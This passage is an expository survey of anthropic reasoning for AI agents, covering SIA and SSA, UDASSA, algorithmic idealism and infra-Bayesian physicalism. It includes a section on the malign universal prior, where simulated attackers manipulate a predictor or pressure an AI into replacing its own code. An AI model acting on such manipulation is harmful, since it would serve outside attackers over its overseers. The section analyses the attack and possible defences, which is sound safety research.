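They also prove a result for any rule, provided that the universes are independent and have the same chances, an observer's evidence concerns only their own universe, and worlds that contain the same evidence gain or lose credence together. If *p* is the chance that a universe has observers, then an observer's existence is evidence for *n* universes over one whenever *n* is between 1 and 1/*p*. The proof for two universes compares the chance that exactly one is inhabited, 2*p*(1 − *p*), with the chance that a single universe is inhabited, *p*. If *p* is 0.1, these are 18% and 10%. A second theorem covers larger numbers of universes but needs a less secure assumption, that the evidence wouldn't count against many universes if all of them were inhabited.

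To treat its existence as evidence in the usual Bayesian way, an agent needs a prior probability of not existing as an agent. Isaacs and colleagues provide one by adding to each world a "null center", which stands for not being any of that world's observers. Under their version of SIA, each of the hundred tails copies gets 1/100 of the probability of tails. The single heads copy gets 1/100 of the probability of heads, and the null center gets the other 99/100. Conditioning on being an agent then gives tails a probability of 100/101. Under SSA, the heads copy gets the whole probability of heads, so the null center gets probability only in worlds with no observers. Under both rules, therefore, running is conclusive evidence against a world in which nothing runs the program.

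### Why a Cartesian agent cannot ask

A Cartesian agent has no null center, because it takes its own existence as an axiom. If *R* is "I am running" and *H* is any hypothesis, then *P*(*R* | *H*) is 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(R)}=P(H)$$

The agent can still be uncertain about how the engineers' coin landed, which is a fact about its environment. But heads and tails lead to the same first image, so finding itself running is not evidence for either one.

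The same is true of theories about where the agent came from. Suppose that in one theory a factory builds robots, and *G* runs with probability 1/2. In a rival theory there is only drifting dust, which forms a chip running *G* with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The factory theory takes 30 more bits to describe, so its prior odds are 2⁻³⁰, and both theories predict the same images once *G* is running. An agent that counts its existence as evidence multiplies these odds by 2³⁹ and favours the factory by 512 to 1. A Cartesian agent leaves the odds at 2⁻³⁰ and favours the dust by about a billion to one.

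Later images could change the agent's mind, for instance if the camera showed the factory and the dust theory hadn't predicted that. If images keep arriving, that also counts against hypotheses in which they would have stopped, as in Martin and colleagues' result about AIXI. Both kinds of evidence come from after the agent started running, so neither supports the factory hypothesis for explaining why the agent started.

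## Weighting copies by how briefly they can be described

The universal prior gives a program less weight the longer the directions it needs to find the delivery robot's camera in a simulated world. Under a proposal called UDASSA, each copy of an agent likewise gets less weight the longer the directions needed to find it. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption".

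The wiki page *UDASSA* credits the idea to Wei Dai, who proposed it on an internet mailing list. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, apparently reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory. In *UD + ASSA*, Hal Finney (2005) adopted the universal prior to explain what exists and, more tentatively, the self-selection assumption to explain what an observer should expect.

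### Paying for the world and for the directions

Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* divides experience into observer-moments, periods too short for the observer to notice any change. As in the universal prior, the weight of an observer-moment is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs that output it, where *l* is a program's length in bits.

Observers should expect to find themselves in moments with high weight. Finney strongly suspected that, for observers like us, most of this weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. If the parts take *W* and *D* bits, the program contributes 2^−(*W*+*D*) to the weight.

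Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a world in which 1,025 machines run the robot's program on the same history. One machine is at the exact centre of the world, and directions to it take 50 bits. The other 1,024 are scattered, and directions to each take 70 bits.

| Location | Copies | Bits for each copy | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 1,050 | 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰ |
| Scattered | 1,024 | 1,070 | 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁰ |

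The copy at the centre outweighs all the others together by 1,024 to 1. Elga's principle would give the agent a credence of about 0.1% that it is the central copy, while UDASSA gives 99.9%. Matching that copy's weight would take about a million scattered copies.

Extra copies add weight, and Finney says exact duplicates do too. But if coin flips determine each bit of the program, the chance that the first 1,000 flips spell out this world is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and all the copies in it have to share that weight. A theory therefore can't gain weight without limit by predicting more observers, as it can under SIA. SIA gave no credences when the engineers started 2ᵏ copies after *k* coin tosses. Under UDASSA, the weight for *k* tosses is at most 2⁻ᵏ of the total, so the credences are well defined.

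Under UDASSA, an agent can also treat the fact that it is running as evidence. In the factory and dust comparison, it takes about 40 bits to specify a history in which the drifting dust forms the right chip, and one bit to specify a history in which the factory builds the robot. With the factory theory's 30 extra bits, the totals are about 40 bits for the dust and 31 for the factory. This favors the factory by 2⁹, or 512, to 1, the same ratio an agent gets by conditioning on its own existence.

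### Infinite worlds and split computers

An agent can't assign the same positive credence to each of infinitely many copies, but it can assign them unequal positive credences. Suppose a world contains an endless row of copies numbered from 1, and the description that locates each copy is its number, written in a standard binary code that marks where each number ends.

| Copy number | Bits for each copy | Weight of each copy | Combined weight |
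|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The combined weights halve from row to row and add up to 1. Weatherson's Morgan, who couldn't spread her credence evenly over infinitely many serial numbers, could use these weights and be 50% confident that she has the lowest number. The endless line of copies has only about 0.1% more weight than its first 1,023 copies, so finding itself running doesn't make an agent certain that the world is infinite.

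Some people hope that unequal weights will also deal with Boltzmann brains. Suppose a history contains a million bits that have to come out right by chance. Directions that pick a random spot then have a probability of at most about 2^−1,000,000 of landing on a Boltzmann brain with that history, however many such brains the universe contains. Directions that search for the history have to include those bits, which also takes a million bits. If an ordinary observer with the same history takes only a few thousand bits to find, that observer gets almost all the weight.

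Christiano applied UDASSA to a computer two atoms thick that someone splits down the middle into two working computers, each one atom thick. If only whole copies count, the number jumps from one to two at some point during the split, and it is hard to say when. Under UDASSA, each layer has its own directions both before and after the split. If each set of directions takes *D* bits, the total weight is 2 × 2⁻ᴰ throughout, so nobody has to decide what counts as one copy.

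A drawback is that a run on the thick computer counts twice as much as a run on a thin one. Shaving a layer off the computer would then reduce its program's weight as much as a coin flip that might shut the program down, even though the program couldn't detect the shaving. One way to avoid this is to suppose that the shortest directions identify the computer as an object and follow it over time. Losing a layer would then make little difference, and after a split, the directions to each half would need one more bit to specify which half to follow. Whether thickness matters therefore depends on whether the shortest directions follow objects in this way.

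### What the weights depend on

Nobody knows what the shortest directions are like, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for a given output in general. The choice affects even simple cases. Take the fair coin that leads to one copy if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails:

| How the directions pick out a copy | Credence in tails |
|---|---|
| By coordinates, equally long for every copy | 99% |
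| By number, in the code above | 66% |
| By choosing at random among the copies | 50% |

The first answer is SIA's and the last is SSA's. An advocate of UDASSA could reach either one by guessing at directions that produce it, so it is hard to count an appealing answer as evidence for the theory. The shortest program might not even divide neatly into a description of a world and directions for finding a copy in it.

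The weights also depend on the programming language. *Summary of UDASSA* recommends the universal prior partly because universal priors for different computers stay within a constant factor of each other, but that factor may be huge. If a translator between two languages takes 100 bits, changing the language can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. When a reasoner is predicting a long sequence, the data eventually make up for a poor choice of language. But two copies with the same history have the same data, so the data can't correct their credences about which copy they are.

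Even if everyone accepts the description language, the weights can seem to lead to bad bets. Suppose there are two copies, and the code above gives the first four times the weight of the second. Each is offered a bet that gains 1 point if it is copy 1 and loses 2 points if it is copy 2. With credences of 80% and 20%, the bet has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, so both accept, and together they lose a point every time. If the copies are alike apart from their numbers, it is hard to see why either should expect to be copy 1.

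Some sympathisers reply that the weights measure how much an agent cares about each copy, but caring less about someone because their room has a longer number is no easier to defend. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), a discussion of Dai's objections, Finney himself found it compelling that, if one outcome contained 91 different people and the other only one, he should expect to be in the larger group. But he suggested that people would ignore this probability when choosing, and pick whatever gave their survivors the best chances.

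Dai also pointed out that the universal prior gives zero probability to worlds that no program can generate, such as one containing a device that solves the halting problem. Adopting the prior as a theory of what exists therefore requires absolute certainty that there are no such devices (Finney 2005, *Problems with the Universal Distribution*).

### Taking the next experience as basic

UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but doesn't link the moments into lives. Suppose the engineers copy the robot's program at noon and copy the copy at one o'clock, so that there are three runs at two o'clock. The program might expect to be the original with probability 1/2, because the noon copying left two runs, or 1/3, because there are now three. UDASSA doesn't determine which probability is right, and *Summary of UDASSA* leaves open whether an observer is first one moment and then another.

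Algorithmic Idealism, the view that a person is an unembedded pattern, starts instead from the question of what an agent should expect to observe next. Müller sets it out in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026). In the version that McQueen and Müller discuss, the pattern at any moment is a "self state", which includes unconscious memories as well as experiences. In the simplest model, it is a string of bits *x* that only ever grows, so the model assumes that nobody forgets anything. The chance that the next bit is *b* is

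$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}$$

where *P* is the universal prior, normalised so that programs that stop printing drop out. McQueen and Müller describe *P*(*b* | *x*) as an objective chance, because *x* may be a pattern that can't hold beliefs.

The model predicts that you will probably seem to live in an external world, even though its assumptions don't include one. If a program of *K* bits can simulate a world and track your pattern in it, there is a chance of at least 2⁻ᴷ that your experiences will eventually follow that world's probabilities. This lower bound is tiny for any particular world, but it is larger for simpler worlds.

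Since the chances don't depend on the number of copies, loading the robot's history into a thousand simulators makes the program no more likely to see what they display than loading it into one. The chances depend on whether the simulated images are a compressible continuation of the history, so the program is likely to see another street but not a sudden purple ocean. McQueen and Müller therefore say that you should expect to wake up in some types of simulation but not in others.

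*Algorithmic Idealism* also concludes that shutting down a simulation does not, in general, terminate the people in it. This conclusion is justified only if the decision to normalise is justified. Normalisation makes the probabilities of the possible next states sum to one, so a simulated person's state still has a successor even when the engineers see the run stop. In the terms used for AIXI, the model has no semimeasure loss to interpret as death.

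Under this theory, an agent should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. A program that prints an ordinary life and then switches to noise has to specify when to switch. If the history contains a million bits, an arbitrary moment takes about 20 bits to specify, so a switch to noise now is roughly a million times less likely than ordinary experience continuing. A moment marked by a simple observation, such as the first time every pixel goes black, takes fewer bits, so the problem of privilege arises here too. If the theory is right, cosmologists also can't reject a model merely because it predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

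### The case for and against algorithmic idealism

McQueen and Müller wrote their 2026 paper as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out exactly where they disagree. McQueen believes in a fundamental physical world, and Müller defends the theory. Müller mainly argues that you can't work out from physics what someone who is about to be duplicated should expect. From the outside, there is one person now and several later, with nothing else to be uncertain about. Müller thinks it still makes sense for the person to ask what to expect, and that algorithmic probability gives the answer.

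McQueen objects that it is unclear what the chances are chances *of*. If selves exist in addition to self states and jump from one state to the next, your relative might, by bad luck, jump into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain during an ordinary conversation with you. It is unclear who or what you would then be talking to. A self might instead be just a convenient way of grouping similar mental states, as Derek Parfit held. But McQueen argues that Parfit's groups depend on continuity in space and time, which states outside any physical world don't have.

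Müller replies that the theory needs no selves. After *n* rounds of duplication, 2ⁿ conscious people remember being Alice, and she can use the formula to work out what to expect even though there is no further fact about which one she became. He compares the theory to quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can test quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment, and both authors acknowledge that Alice's probabilities generally can't be tested this way. They agree that the interpretation needs more work.

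McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains. In one of Müller's earlier examples, an insect is walking towards the edge of a table, and its self state may contain enough information to make a fall likely even if the insect isn't aware of the edge. A Boltzmann brain's state might similarly contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make disintegration predictable. Müller answers that nearly all Boltzmann brains are surrounded by random fluctuations unrelated to their own states, so those states contain no such traces. That seems right for typical Boltzmann brains. But McQueen's point shows that people don't know their whole self state, and the authors agree that the theory doesn't yet say how someone should form expectations from the part they do know.

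### How other beings could exploit the prior

An agent that relies on the shortest programs that fit its history may be relying on one that contains intelligent beings. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such beings could use the agent's reliance on the program to control the agent. People call this problem the malign universal prior, or an acausal attack, because the attackers never physically interact with their target.

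*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of people who feed a predictor a sensor's data and ask for the next bits, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They want the person's answer early so that they can act on it. If the prediction comes from a program whose inhabitants want to take over the system, it could be a manipulative message instead of the person's answer.

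The argument needs five premises:

1. Some very short programs generate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other worlds and realise that they could do it through somebody's universal prior.
3. They can work out who is using such a prior for an important decision, and reproduce that agent's data so far.
4. They can put the data where a short set of directions will find it.
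5. The whole arrangement takes fewer bits than the true explanation, which consists of physics and a bridge to the agent's sensors.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. The bridge is probably the longest part of the true explanation, but the attackers can make their own bridge short, for example by writing the agent's data in the first cell of their universe. They must still single out this agent's data, but only from data used to make important decisions, whereas an ordinary bridge must specify one camera among all the places in a universe.

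Suppose, using invented numbers, that physics takes 300 bits to describe and the bridge to the robot's camera takes 500, for a total of 800. The attackers' universe takes 100 bits and the directions to their output take 50. One such civilisation in a million makes the attempt and gets the output right, which adds 20 bits, and choosing the robot's camera as the target adds 400. The total is 570, so the agent should be almost certain that it is in the attackers' simulation. If choosing the target took 650 bits, the true explanation would be 20 bits shorter. No image can help the agent tell the two explanations apart until the attackers change the data, and they may only need to do that once.

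The first premise is the least controversial. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, points to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose very simple rules produce very complex results. But the agent gets no predictions from such a program until it has run long enough for life to evolve and study other universes. The universal prior ignores running time, whereas any real computer would have to stop long before then.

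Critics of the fourth premise point out that beings inside a program can't see what it prints. If the program's output rule is independent of their physics, intelligence won't help them guess it. Christiano replies that they needn't be certain, because they can try many channels that take few resources. He argues that an output rule is more likely to pick up a signal designed to be easy to find than the output of a camera built for another purpose. The dispute remains open because nobody has counted the output rules, and it doesn't depend on how much computing power the beings have.

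The beings in the second premise are also trying to work out where they are, so the same trick could fool them. One participant in the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks why they would spend resources making the universal prior less reliable for everyone in their position. The attack makes more sense if the attackers differ from their targets, for instance because only the targets rely naively on the prior.

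The blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote that post, focuses on the third premise. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. If they simulate someone who uses an approximation that includes their own universe, their simulation has to contain itself and runs slower than the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the agent reads their output, that moment is in their past. Practical predictors also favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is slow.

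Defenders reply in the same discussion that the beings can reason about the agent without simulating it in detail, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will choose between them without building a copy of the government. This answers the point about the lag, but nostalgebraist doubts that an approximation is good enough, because each approximate prior contains beings who use a cruder approximation, and small errors might change the result completely. The defenders answer that chess programs play well even with crude assumptions about moves far ahead.

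Reflective oracles would remove the infinite regress, but the beings might still be unable to send a chosen message. If a message depends on the oracle's prediction of that message, the only consistent prediction may be random noise. Another commenter argues that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages are consistent, the beings can still convey 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion offers a formal model that would show whether the beings could send a chosen message.

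*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that penalising slow programs, the obvious defence for an agent with limited computing power, probably wouldn't be enough, because a hypothesis could reach the attackers' message by abstract reasoning that is both short and fast. A commenter asks how such reasoning could determine the message without simulating the attackers. Unless it can, the attack requires enormous computing power. If it can, a capable but limited agent might reason its way to the same belief, although it could also recognise the attack and decide not to act on the belief.

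The attack remains possible if the agent counts physical copies of itself instead of programs. Aliens could build many predictors, give each one the same data as the original and then feed them a different continuation. They could even use real planets, which the post calls "zoos", so the agent couldn't dismiss them as unreal. Giving more weight to copies whose decisions affect more of the universe might help, but the agent would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and aliens could exploit any mistake.

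One commenter suggests reducing the attackers' advantage by making the agent's own source code take few bits to mention. "Find where this code is running" would then be a short bridge to the real robot as well as to the simulation. Infra-Bayesian physicalism weakens the attack in a similar way, by building the agent's source code into the theory.

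## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: inferring which computations are running

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), Kosoy and Appel's theory from 2021, starts with a test for whether the physical world is running a program. The world is running the program if a different output from the program would require something in the world to be different. If everything in the world could stay the same despite the different output, the program may not be running.

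When the delivery robot's program *G* outputs "stop" on an empty road, the motor stays off, but it would have turned on if *G* had output "drive". A rock by the roadside would have been the same either way, so it gives no reason to think that *G* is running.

Under this test, "running" covers more than it does in ordinary speech. A lookup table that lists *G*'s answers passes, and so does an opponent who predicts *G*'s answer by studying its source code without executing it. An agent that cares about *G*'s intermediate steps can treat each step as a separate program and test whether each one is running too.

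### Beliefs about mathematics and physics together

A computational universe, written *y*, assigns an output to every program on some finite list. The set of all computational universes is Γ. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. Even programs that never halt get an output. Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless because the agent will never see evidence about that output.

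A physical state, written *x*, describes the whole history of a possible physical world. The set of physical states, Φ, can differ between hypotheses, so one hypothesis may describe particles and another fields.

A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about *y* and *x*, expressed as a set of distributions over pairs of the two. It has to link *y* to *x*. For example, someone who runs an unfamiliar program on a laptop doesn't know the program's output or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that the two will match.

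Kosoy and Appel let the probabilities in each member of the set add up to less than 1, as in a semimeasure, and call such members contributions. The set must include every mixture of its members and every contribution that is nowhere larger than some member. The agent uses losses instead of rewards, and judges a policy by the highest expected loss that any member gives it.

The last ingredient is α, the set of computational universes that can't be distinguished using the physical state. Suppose the list contains only two programs, *G* on an empty road and *G* on a crowded road, and each outputs either "stop" or "drive". Then there are four computational universes.

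| Universes in α | What is running |
|---|---|
| All four | Neither program |
| The two in which *G* stops on an empty road | *G* on the empty road |
| Only the one in which *G* drives on an empty road and stops on a crowded one | *G* on both roads |
| The two in which *G* gives the same answer on both roads | Neither program by itself, although the world contains the fact that their answers agree |

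A second chip running *G* on the same image would leave α unchanged, so α doesn't record the number of identical copies. Kosoy told Filan that this number isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear how many there are if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic-ray errors. The theory does distinguish copies with different histories, such as one that sees a red room and one that sees a green room.

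### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a belief about pairs (*y*, *x*) into a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*). A contribution θ over triples belongs to the new belief, Br(Θ), if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives positive probability to a triple only if *y* is in α.
2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta$$

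Condition 1 says that the actual outputs of the programs must be among those that the physical state leaves open.

Condition 2 is easiest to read from right to left. The function *s* replaces each computational universe with another, without changing α or *x*. Next, χ deletes every case in which the new universe is not in α (elΓ is the set of pairs in which *y* is in α). Then pr drops α, which leaves a contribution over pairs of a computational universe and *x*. The original hypothesis must allow this contribution.

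The condition means that if the physical state doesn't distinguish between the universes in α, swapping one for another must not contradict the hypothesis. One of the functions *s* changes nothing, so the condition also requires θ to agree with the original hypothesis once α is dropped.

### A program and a brake light

Suppose the list contains only one program, *G* on an empty road, and the only physical fact is whether the robot's brake light is on. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about *G*'s output, but it knows how the light depends on that output.

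| *G*'s output | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stop) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 (drive) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The total variation distance between the two rows is half the sum of the differences between them, (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6.

*G* is not running if α contains both outputs. Let *u* be the probability that *G* is not running and the light is on. Condition 2 lets us change every output to 0, which moves all of *u* to "output 0, light on". Under the hypothesis, that case has probability at most 0.9, so *u* is at most 0.9. Changing every output to 1 instead moves *u* to "output 1, light on", which lowers the limit to 0.3. By the same argument, the probability that *G* is not running and the light is off is at most 0.1. The highest probability that *G* is not running is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

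This is like a light with two possible controllers. With probability 0.4, something unrelated to *G* controls the light and turns it on three times out of four. With probability 0.6, *G* controls it, turning it on by stopping and off by driving. The light is therefore on with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if *G* stops and 0.3 if *G* drives, as in the table.

The lowest probability that *G* is not running is 0, because a more detailed description of the world might include the current in the motor, which could show that *G* was running. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding physical detail can only reveal more running programs. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. This leads to the monotonicity principle, a restriction on what the agent can value, which a 2025 revision of the theory removes.

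An agent with several hypotheses has to apply the bridge transform to each one before combining the results. Suppose the light is on exactly when *G* stops according to one hypothesis, and exactly when *G* drives according to another. *G* is certainly running under both. But if the agent mixed the hypotheses half and half before applying the transform, the light would be on with probability 0.5 whatever *G* did, and the transform would allow that *G* is not running.

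### Why a single distribution is not enough

Now suppose that the agent has a precise credence of 50% in each output instead of Knightian uncertainty. Let *u* be the total probability that *G* is not running, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities that it is running with output 0 and with output 1. Changing every output to 0 gives output 0 a probability of *u* + *r*₀, which the hypothesis limits to 1/2. Changing every output to 1 gives the same limit for *u* + *r*₁. Adding the two gives

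$$2u+r_0+r_1\le 1$$

In a full probability distribution, *u* + *r*₀ + *r*₁ is exactly 1, so *u* must be 0. *G* therefore counts as running even if the brake light is unrelated to it, and so does any other program. Contributions whose probabilities total less than 1 can still have a positive *u*, so Kosoy says only that "more or less" all programs are always running.

Precise credences also make it hard to compare actions. To evaluate driving, the agent keeps only the members of its belief that give stopping a probability of 0. If it was 99% sure that it would stop, these members have a total probability of at most 1%, so their expected loss is at most 1% of the greatest possible loss. Driving therefore looks almost perfect even if a lorry is coming. Kosoy calls this kind of illusory perfect outcome "Nirvana". If the agent instead has complete Knightian uncertainty about its action, its belief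 includes a full distribution for each option, so the comparison works.

### How the agent finds itself and chooses

For every history *h*, *G*(*h*) is a program on the list. An agent that knows its own source code can therefore use the bridge transform to find which histories the world is running it on. Kosoy explained to Filan that a hypothesis predicts the agent will see a red room if the state of the world depends on which hand the agent would raise on seeing one. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify which physical states count as seeing red.

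The agent's losses depend on what programs output (*y*) and which of them are running (α). They can't depend directly on physical states, because each hypothesis may describe those states differently. If they did, an agent that wanted diamonds, like the one Soares imagined, would need another bridge from each hypothesis to that goal.

Kosoy and Appel propose that such an agent choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and then care whether the world is running the computations that simulate histories containing diamonds. The agent would then value a simulated diamond as much as an ordinary one. Kosoy accepted this when talking to Filan, and said that people may find it objectionable or liberating. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to apply the method if the chosen theory of physics involves chance.

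The loss of a policy π is

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)=\big(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta\ltimes\Theta)\cap\top_{C^{\pi}}\big)(L)$$

Here ζ gives the prior probability of each hypothesis, and Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) is the combined belief after the bridge transform. *C*^π is the set of pairs (*y*, α) in which the agent behaves as π requires. The intersection keeps only the members of the belief that assign probability 0 to every pair outside *C*^π, and the formula gives the highest expected value of the loss *L* among them. The agent chooses the policy that minimizes this value.

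In the brake light example, suppose the loss is 10 if *G* is not running, 4 if it is running and stops, and 2 if it is running and drives.

| Policy | Not running | Running | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.4 × 10 | 0.6 × 4 | 6.4 |
| Drive | 0.4 × 10 | 0.6 × 2 | 5.2 |

The agent drives. The possibility that it isn't running adds 4 points to both policies, so it has no effect on the choice.

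Kosoy and Appel also prove that a selfish agent gives each policy the same value under their theory as under the Cartesian model if an ordinary environment surrounds the agent and nothing else depends on its program. The values can differ if the agent uses a computer to simulate itself. A physicalist agent should then expect to experience the simulations as well.

### Copies with false memories

Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious rule for when a pair (*y*, α) agrees with a policy, which is that *G* must output what the policy prescribes on every history. They reject it because it makes the agent responsible for copies that somebody has started with fake memories. An agent that always had to allow for such copies could never trust its memory, so it could never learn.

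Under their "fair" rule, *G* has to follow the policy only on histories that pass two tests:

- At every earlier step of the history, the world is running *G* on the history up to that point, and *G* outputs the action that the history records.
- If the history includes results from a computer that the agent uses, those results are correct.

Suppose the engineers start the simulator with an invented memory in which the robot drove into a canal yesterday. If nothing ran *G* on yesterday's images, or if *G* would have stopped at the canal, the memory fails the first test. The agent then treats the simulated copy's actions as outside its control.

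A gap in time doesn't make a memory false. If the engineers switch the robot off for a week and then restart it from the same history, every recorded step is still a real run of *G*. Kosoy gave Filan a similar answer about sleep.

Kosoy and Appel prove that, under the fair rule, the actions a policy assigns to histories that it rules out make no difference. This was the only result supporting the rule at the time, and they described it as tentative.

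The rule does not protect against a simulator that feeds *G* false images from *G*'s first step. *G* still runs at each step and chooses the recorded actions, so the history passes both tests and the agent is answerable for what it does at the end.

### What the theory gains

Kosoy and Appel's main claim is that their hypotheses need no bridge. A hypothesis can state the laws of physics as briefly as physicists can, and the bridge transform adds nothing to its length because the transform is a fixed part of the agent. This solves the problem of the towel over the camera. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when the image goes black would have to describe the camera in physical terms, or refer to the computation *G* performs on black images, which takes about as many bits as *G*'s source code.

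But a hypothesis still has to specify how physics depends on the outputs of programs. *G* doesn't appear in the laws that govern a chip. To believe that the chip's voltages depend on *G*(*h*), the agent must have worked out that a chip with this wiring does what *G* does, or learned it from experience. IBP therefore moves part of the bridge into the agent's beliefs about mathematics. This seems a better place for it, since the connection is a mathematical fact and not an extra law of nature. It is hard to say how many bits this saves, because Kosoy and Appel didn't define a simplicity prior for their hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that it wouldn't be difficult to construct one from programs that consult an oracle, whose answers would be the source of Knightian uncertainty.

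A second advantage is that the agent doesn't assume it exists. It can more or less ignore a hypothesis that implies nothing runs *G*, because no policy would change the loss. If the choice of policy matters equally whenever *G* runs, the factory theory in the earlier comparison has 512 times as much influence on the decision as the theory with only drifting dust. An agent that treats its existence as evidence gets the same ratio, but the physicalist agent chooses its whole policy in advance and never updates.

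Hypotheses with too many copies also lose influence. If a universe is so large that *G* runs by chance on every possible history, good and bad histories all occur whatever policy the agent chooses, so the loss hardly changes. This is a more practical response to Boltzmann brains than calculating the odds of being one, but it depends on what the agent values. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that such a universe keeps its influence if the loss depends only on the agent's actions, not on its observations, though they consider such examples contrived.

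The last claimed gain is some protection against beings who simulate the agent in order to control it. Kosoy told Filan that such attackers might make something wonderful happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a program they chose, and something terrible happen if it doesn't. A real AI that expects the same in reality would discover its mistake only after replacing itself.

Under IBP, neither the true explanation of the agent's images nor the attackers' explanation needs a bridge, so the attackers can't gain an advantage from a shorter one. They may still have simpler physics, and both hypotheses still depend on how likely their worlds are to run *G* on this history. So Kosoy and Appel claim only that the false hypotheses would not be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They hope this would be enough for "consensus" algorithms, in which an agent relies on what its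 leading hypotheses agree on.

### Why a universal prior does not make AIXI a physicalist

One might expect AIXI to learn to reason like a physicalist, and so get these benefits without the new theory. A selfish physicalist agent behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, and the universal prior gives some weight to every computable prior.

Kosoy and Appel reply that a description of the unusual prior has to include the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so for AIXI the description would be infinitely long.

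A computable agent has source code, but the code of a very intelligent agent may be long. Kosoy and Appel measure a program's intelligence by how rarely a random policy does at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 does, the program scores 10 bits. When the random policies come from a simplicity prior, a 10,000-bit program has roughly a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of being drawn itself, so it can't score much more than 10,000 bits. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent must therefore have a long program, and any hypothesis that includes this program has a tiny prior weight. The agent could still learn to be a physicalist, but it would need a lot of data.

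The argument also works in reverse, since a physicalist agent needs its own source code to describe a Cartesian world. Kosoy and Appel suggest that measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's code might make the two views roughly equivalent for selfish agents. They note that the argument is less clear for agents with limited computing power, which can be intelligent without long programs.

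Kosoy later qualified the argument when talking to Filan. If a Cartesian agent has a computer to experiment with, a short program on that computer might be a version of the agent. For example, AIXI would be a short program on a computer that could solve the halting problem. The agent could then refer to its own code with a short description and might discover physicalism by itself. Kosoy still thought that starting with a physicalist agent would be better, and that predicting what the Cartesian agent would come to believe would require the theory anyway.

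### The extension to quantum mechanics

A hypothesis in IBP gives probabilities to physical states, but quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for quantities that can't be measured together, such as a particle's position and momentum. It gives only the probabilities of each measurement's results, using a formula called the Born rule. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a hypothesis in which every measurable quantity has a value, with probabilities given by the Born rule, and there is complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated. The bridge transform then determines the histories on which the world runs the agent.

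The natural comparison is with the Copenhagen interpretation, on which each observation has a single result and the quantum state "collapses" to match it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tests four claims of exact or close agreement in a simple model, and all four turn out to be false in general:

- The highest probability that the agent is not running on a history equals the Copenhagen probability that the history doesn't occur.
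- The agent never runs on two conflicting histories.
- Every policy has the same expected loss under both theories.
- The average loss per step of every policy becomes the same in the long run.

A weaker relationship does hold. If a set of complete histories has a Born probability of *p*, the highest probability *P* that the agent runs on none of them satisfies

$$1-\sqrt{2p-p^2}\;\le\;P\;\le\;1-p$$

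If *p* is one in ten thousand, *P* is between about 98.6% and 99.99%, so an agent will rarely run on very unlikely histories. For a fair quantum coin, *P* is between 13% and 50%. In an example with two actions, *P* is 13%, the lowest possible value, so the agent runs on each result with a probability of at least 87% and on both with a probability of at least 73%.

Kosoy had earlier told Filan that the construction involved only one universe, in which the agent has several copies only if it does strange experiments on itself. The coin example shows that this isn't true in general, although it may become true as the number of possible actions grows. IBP is therefore closer to the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result occurs, but in IBP some branches may not be running, and the theory gives probabilities for which ones are.

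The two theories also give the same best achievable loss per step in the long run if the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other. Otherwise, a single early measurement can determine every later loss, in which case the difference between the theories never averages out.

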